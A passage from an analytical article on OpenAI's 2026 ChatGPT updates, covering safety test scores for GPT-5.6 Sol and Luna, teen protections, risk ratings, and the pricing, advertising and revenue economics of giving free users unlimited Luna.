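- how large an increase the results could rule out

The last of these matters most, because a finding of no increase is much more reassuring if the experiment could have detected a 20% rise than if it could have missed a tripling.

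As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the investigation it promised. The closest follow-up is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has had an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna since 22 September. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between these models and their GPT-5.6 counterparts in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

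This doesn't settle the question, because the GPT-5.6 models in that comparison appear to be the July versions, whose health scores exactly match those in the appendix. If so, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol with a model that had scored 0.856 on self-harm in July. Matching that score would still leave GPT-6 Sol well below the June model's 0.967. The weakness may therefore have continued into the model that became the subscribers' default in October.

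OpenAI reports significant gains for the larger GPT-6 Astra on a different set of difficult conversations, in which signs of self-harm or violence emerge gradually. In Chat, however, Astra is available only on Pro.

### The first tests for users under 18

OpenAI holds its models to stricter rules for users it believes are under 18, on topics such as dieting, alcohol and sexual content. The August card was the first in which OpenAI published separate tests of how well the models follow these rules.

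| Under-18 tests | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

OpenAI describes these results confusingly. It reports "gains" on age-restricted goods and sexual content, then writes that "no statistically significant differences were observed" between the new models and the old ones. It also leaves out the largest improvement, on eating disorders, even though the gain it reports on sexual content is less than one point in 100 for Sol.

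The two statements are hard to reconcile. By a simple test at the usual 5% level, a rise from 0.635 to 0.808 is statistically significant with more than about 50 prompts. OpenAI may have used fewer prompts, or a stricter test that accounts for multiple comparisons. The sentence may also be a mistake.

The improvements on eating disorders and age-restricted goods are probably real. On eating disorders, all three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored between 0.635 and 0.657, while both new models scored about 0.81. On age-restricted goods, the old versions scored between 0.705 and 0.756, and both new models scored higher. Chance is unlikely to produce such a clear gap between old and new models in both categories.

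Even so, about one in five responses to the eating disorder prompts broke OpenAI's rules for teenagers. OpenAI calls this "strong performance", which is generous even though the prompts are deliberately difficult.

Emotional reliance is the only category in which both new models scored lower than the June version. The gap is small, but scores for emotional reliance also fell in the simulated conversations. OpenAI particularly wants to prevent this kind of attachment in teenagers, so these scores are worth watching in later tests.

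In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. GPT-6 Luna scored higher than its predecessor in five categories. Its score on self-harm was lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI gave the August models extra training for younger users. According to OpenAI's announcement, the models should avoid romantic roleplay and shouldn't encourage dangerous challenges or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, they should suggest talking to someone the teenager trusts.

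Twelve days later, OpenAI added a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). ChatGPT places people in this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. It covers both Free and paid personal plans, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), so a teenager who pays for Plus keeps its protections.

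Under the updated rules, ChatGPT shouldn't use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. It warns them before they upload a sensitive image, and steers them towards step-by-step help when they seem to want it to do their homework. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that ChatGPT suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Teenagers and parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

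Parents who link their account to their child's can manage some settings but can't read the conversations. They may get a limited alert about possible self-harm or an eating disorder, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. If a teenager unlinks the account, ChatGPT tells the parent.

Most of this depends on recognising who is a teenager. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 gets the stricter rules only if the software works out their age. When OpenAI began introducing age prediction, it said it would use the under-18 version whenever it wasn't confident of someone's age, and let adults verify theirs. Mistaking an adult for a teenager is safer than the reverse, though some adults will have to prove their age to get the ordinary service back. OpenAI's safety scores don't measure how often the software guesses correctly.

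### A High-rated model as the free default

OpenAI separately rates its models for risks of severe harm. In biology and chemistry, a "High" rating, one level below "Critical", means the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known, severe threat. In cybersecurity, it means the model could remove obstacles that currently limit large-scale attacks.

OpenAI treats August Sol and August Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity, as it did the July versions. In biology, each model exceeded the threshold on three of four tests. Sol scored below both Critical thresholds that OpenAI tested. In cybersecurity, Sol exceeded the High threshold on both main tests, and Luna on one.

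OpenAI didn't run all of its tests on the final models. It ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final versions, and says it didn't train them further in cyber skills afterwards. It didn't rerun its tests of AI self-improvement, which assess how much a model could speed up AI research. July Sol had rated below High in that category, and OpenAI judged the August version to be similarly capable. Both decisions are reasonable for an update meant to change conversational style, but part of the rating therefore depends on the models being as similar as OpenAI believes.

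A High rating means that OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, because a few people might try to misuse the model. It doesn't mean that Luna is dangerous to the person using it. Free users could already use a High-rated model in July, when they got Terra in Codex. Since August, they have also had one for ordinary conversation, with no message limit. The safeguards therefore have to work for very many people, including some who can open a new free account if OpenAI closes their old one.

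OpenAI trains the models to refuse dangerous requests, scans certain conversations, and can restrict or ban accounts. On difficult biology prompts in the most severe category, 95.4% of Sol's responses and 93.7% of Luna's followed policy before any outer safeguards were applied. On cybersecurity prompts from real use, Sol scored 99.9% and Luna 97.4%. On artificial cybersecurity prompts, Sol scored 98.2% and Luna 99.7%.

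Luna may have one fewer layer of protection than Sol. In July, OpenAI introduced classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, but named only Sol and Terra as having them. The August models use the safeguards developed for their July counterparts. OpenAI says it adapts the protection to what each model can do. That makes sense for cybersecurity, where Luna is clearly weaker, but less sense for biology, where Luna exceeded as many High thresholds as Sol.

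OpenAI also tested Sol and Luna against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It found that both resisted them about as well as other recent models, though it calls the results "directional rather than definitive". Sol also scored 1.000 on a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material from a connected app to mislead the model.

Later results suggest that being comparable to recent models wasn't a high standard. In September, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, again probably the July version, on a fixed set of jailbreaks. It refused 5.8% of those in the high-risk biology group, compared with 85.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 73.8% for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI had created these prompts to defeat its earlier models and ran the test without outer safeguards, so a low score was expected, but the result still shows how much GPT-5.6 depended on those safeguards.

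SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Sol before its general release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio noted that answers the safeguards let through can vary a lot in risk, so Sol's answers to the other 34% weren't all dangerous. No comparable outside test of Luna appears to exist, although far more people can use it.

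## Why did OpenAI give free users the small model and subscribers the large one?

OpenAI hasn't said why it chose Luna for the Free plan and Sol for subscribers. The most likely reason is cost. A week before the August announcement, OpenAI cut Luna's price for developers by 80%, which made the same exchange 25 times as expensive on Sol as on Luna. After the cut, advertising could plausibly pay for unlimited free chats with Luna, but not with Sol.

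OpenAI describes the free part of the update as a way to widen access. In its announcement, it linked the change to its mission of making AI benefit everyone and called it a step toward "more abundant intelligence". It also mentioned its billion weekly users in the passage about Sol, although most of them can't use that model. Wider access is a reason to lift the limit on text chats, but it doesn't explain why free users got the small model, because giving everyone Sol would have widened access further.

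Outside writers have offered two compatible explanations. *GPT 5.6 Luna免费不限量后，ChatGPT会员还卖什么* (新浪网, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, argues that OpenAI could put Luna in the Free plan because the model had become cheap to run, while the company keeps charging for stronger models and tools. *OpenAI：免费版升级为GPT-5.6 Luna，付费版模型强化* (杨) stresses competition, which it says is pushing AI companies to give users more for their money.

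### What one exchange costs

Suppose a user sends 1,500 tokens, including the earlier part of the conversation, and gets a 500-token answer. At OpenAI's launch prices for developers, the input costs $0.0075 on Sol and the output costs $0.015, for a total of $0.0225. The same exchange costs $0.0045 on Luna.

Those prices were out of date by August. On 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Sol's price did not change.

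| Model | Launch price per million tokens (input / output) | One exchange at launch | Price from 30 July (input / output) | One exchange from 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $0.0225 | $5 / $30 | $0.0225 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $0.01125 | $2 / $12 | $0.0090 |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.0045 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.0009 |

OpenAI also reduced how much Luna and Terra count against subscribers' allowances in Work and Codex, which is why a business allowance lasts much longer with Luna than you would expect from the model's launch price.

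The new price may also explain why OpenAI could afford the Think button. Developers pay for a model's hidden reasoning as output tokens. If Luna wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token answer, the exchange would cost $0.0069, less than a third of the price of a quick answer from Sol. Terra would have been a compromise for the Free plan, but it costs ten times as much as Luna.

### Why the price is only a rough guide

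A developer price includes a profit margin that OpenAI doesn't publish, and a company can also sell cheaply to win customers. The July cut suggests that OpenAI's prices don't closely follow its costs. OpenAI attributed the cut to efficiency. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published a day earlier, gives figures for two engineering improvements: a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the models, and a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating text. Together, these would lower costs by roughly 30%, far less than the 80% price cut. The second gain came from work on Sol, whose price didn't change.

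OpenAI also says it made dramatic savings through better load balancing, which is how it spreads requests across its machines, but it gives no figure. The rest of Luna's price cut may come from savings OpenAI didn't describe, a smaller profit margin, or both.

The cost of an answer also depends on how busy the machines are, which chips they use, how many requests they process together, and how much earlier work they can reuse. In a conversation, reuse saves the model from processing the earlier messages again with every new question. Developers get a 90% discount on input the system has already processed. If the discount applied to 1,000 of the 1,500 input tokens in the example, the price on Sol would fall from $0.0225 to $0.018. Luna's price would fall by the same proportion.

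Nobody outside OpenAI knows what a free chat costs the company. But even if the ratio between the two models' costs were closer to that of their launch prices, Sol would cost five times as much as Luna to give away. OpenAI also wrote in July that demand for its models was growing faster than its capacity. Machines used to answer free questions with Sol would not be available to subscribers and businesses.

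### How advertising pays for free chats

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system matches ads to the topic of a conversation and can use past chats. The company says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see people's conversations.

OpenAI had already linked advertising to looser limits in January, when it announced that ads would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under the February rules, Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI didn't say in its August announcement whether users who turned ads off also get unlimited text.

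OpenAI's ads business was growing as the company removed limits on text. OpenAI extended ads to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, the week unlimited text was due. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion. That figure scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year, so it isn't money the company had already earned.

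With about a billion weekly users, that came to roughly $1 per user per year. At developer prices, $1 a year would buy fewer than one of the example exchanges a week on Sol and about 21 on Luna, up from about four at Luna's launch price. These averages are crude because subscribers don't see ads and OpenAI didn't sell ads in every country, but they show how much the price cut could matter to a free service.

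Free users who chat more don't necessarily earn OpenAI more money. OpenAI says most ad campaigns now use bids based on clicks or on results such as sales, so a user who ignores every ad may earn it little. During its ad test, OpenAI also kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, so a long free conversation about an illness would cost it money without directly earning any.

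MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that ad agencies had complained of poor results from ChatGPT ads days before OpenAI announced its milestone. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) thought OpenAI hoped to repeat Google's history but didn't accept that the two cases were the same.

### The offer to upgrade

A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, about as much as OpenAI was earning in August from ads shown to 240 average users, so even a few upgrades are valuable. At developer prices, the $20 monthly fee would cover about 889 of the example exchanges on Sol, or 29 a day. Many people presumably send fewer, though longer reasoning and work with files would use up the money faster.

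Before August, Free users who kept running out of messages had a simple reason to pay. The update removed that reason for those who only send text, so OpenAI now has to persuade them that a subscription would get them better answers.

A picture in the August announcement shows the Think button on the Free plan next to a dialog headed "Get smarter answers". The dialog lets users upgrade to Plus or turn on deeper reasoning. They see the paid offer just when they have decided that a quick answer isn't enough, which is probably when they are most willing to consider it. They can still choose the free option, but the heading blurs the difference between a larger model and extra thinking time. OpenAI hasn't said how often the dialog appears or how many people upgrade from it.

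### Cheaper models and rival assistants

Several outside reports connect the July price cut with competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) said cheaper Chinese models were pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices, and noted that such cuts often come months after a launch, while this one came after three weeks. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* predicted that open models from the United States would add to the pressure. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts*, Luna's new price also made it a direct competitor to Google's low-cost Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

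This is good evidence about the developer market, where customers compare prices per token, but weaker evidence about the Free plan, whose users never see a token price. Open models could still affect free users indirectly by making it cheaper for other companies to run free chatbots.

Rival free assistants are a more direct threat, because someone who reaches a limit in ChatGPT can open another chatbot. Removing the limit takes away that reason to leave and keeps people where they can see ads and upgrade offers. This motive is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't stated it, and there is little public evidence of how many people switched because of message limits. The Sina article has one suggestive anecdote about a developer who promised to delete Anthropic's Claude if OpenAI made Luna unlimited in Codex.

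### Does unlimited Luna weaken the case for Plus?

OpenAI may have given away too much. 杨 wrote that free AI plans were already more capable than most ordinary users needed. According to the Sina article, ChatGPT subscriptions used to offer more messages and a stronger model, but the extra messages were no longer a selling point. The small accuracy gap between Sol and Luna on medical, legal and financial questions strengthens the objection, because people might otherwise pay for answers to those questions.

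According to the Sina article, subscribers pay for Sol, deeper reasoning, file and image tools, and the work they can do in Work and Codex. The article cites two Codex users. One found that Luna produced errors in complicated business software and Sol didn't, so they kept Luna for simple jobs. The other used Luna to edit a 52-minute video from a fixed template and noticed no difference from Sol. Two anecdotes are limited evidence, but they suggest that the large model is worth paying for when a task is complicated and unfamiliar.

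That answer is convincing for people who use ChatGPT for long tasks, files or code, but less so for someone who asks a few everyday questions and is happy with the replies. But OpenAI doesn't need most of those people to subscribe. If a minority pays and ads cover the rest, a free plan that satisfies most users can still make business sense.

### What happened to users, subscribers and revenue

The figures published since August come mostly from OpenAI's statements and from press reports based on unnamed sources.

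| | February 2026 | August | End of September | Late November to early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | More than 900 million | 1 billion | 1.2 billion | About 1.2 billion |
| Paying users | More than 50 million consumers and 9 million business users | No figure | No figure | More than 100 million, consumers and businesses together |
| Annualized ad revenue | Testing began | $1 billion | No figure | $2 billion before the holidays, $3 billion after Cyber Monday |
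| Annualized total revenue | No figure | No figure | About $50 billion | About $50 billion |

ChatGPT's audience grew soon after the change. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September. Unlimited chats may have helped, but the audience was already growing before August, and the figures are too rounded to tell exactly when people joined.

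Subscriptions didn't collapse either. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, cautions that the new total includes business plans, while the 50 million announced in February did not. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives the February business figure separately. With those plans included, the February total was about 59 million, so subscriptions grew by roughly 70%. The share of weekly users who pay rose from about one in 15 to one in 12. This counts against the idea that free Luna destroyed demand for paid plans, but most of the growth could have come before August or from businesses.

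OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, helped by demand for newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At the end of November, annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months and about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

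These statements can both be true because they cover different periods and customers. The measure is also imprecise because it combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

Ad revenue grew faster, from a smaller base. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) attributes the two holiday figures to Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, and warns that the higher one may be a seasonal peak. Even $3 billion is only about 6% of $50 billion. Advertising may help cover the cost of free chats, but OpenAI still depends mainly on paying customers.

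These figures can't isolate the effect of the August change. If unlimited Luna had quickly drawn people away from Plus, the third quarter might have shown it, but strong business sales could have hidden the loss. The slowdown in October and November doesn't prove that the objection was right either. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected, and a more generous Free plan is unlikely to explain why businesses did. The Journal's sources mainly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

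OpenAI also changed too many other things within a few months. It launched Work, cut Luna's price, expanded advertising, and released GPT-6 and dots. The price cut alone would reduce income from developers who use Luna unless their usage grew to five times as much.

A better test would compare weekly upgrades and cancellations between people who got unlimited chats and similar people who kept the old limits. OpenAI has published no such figures, and outsiders have no obvious comparison group because OpenAI quickly extended the change to all Free and Go users.
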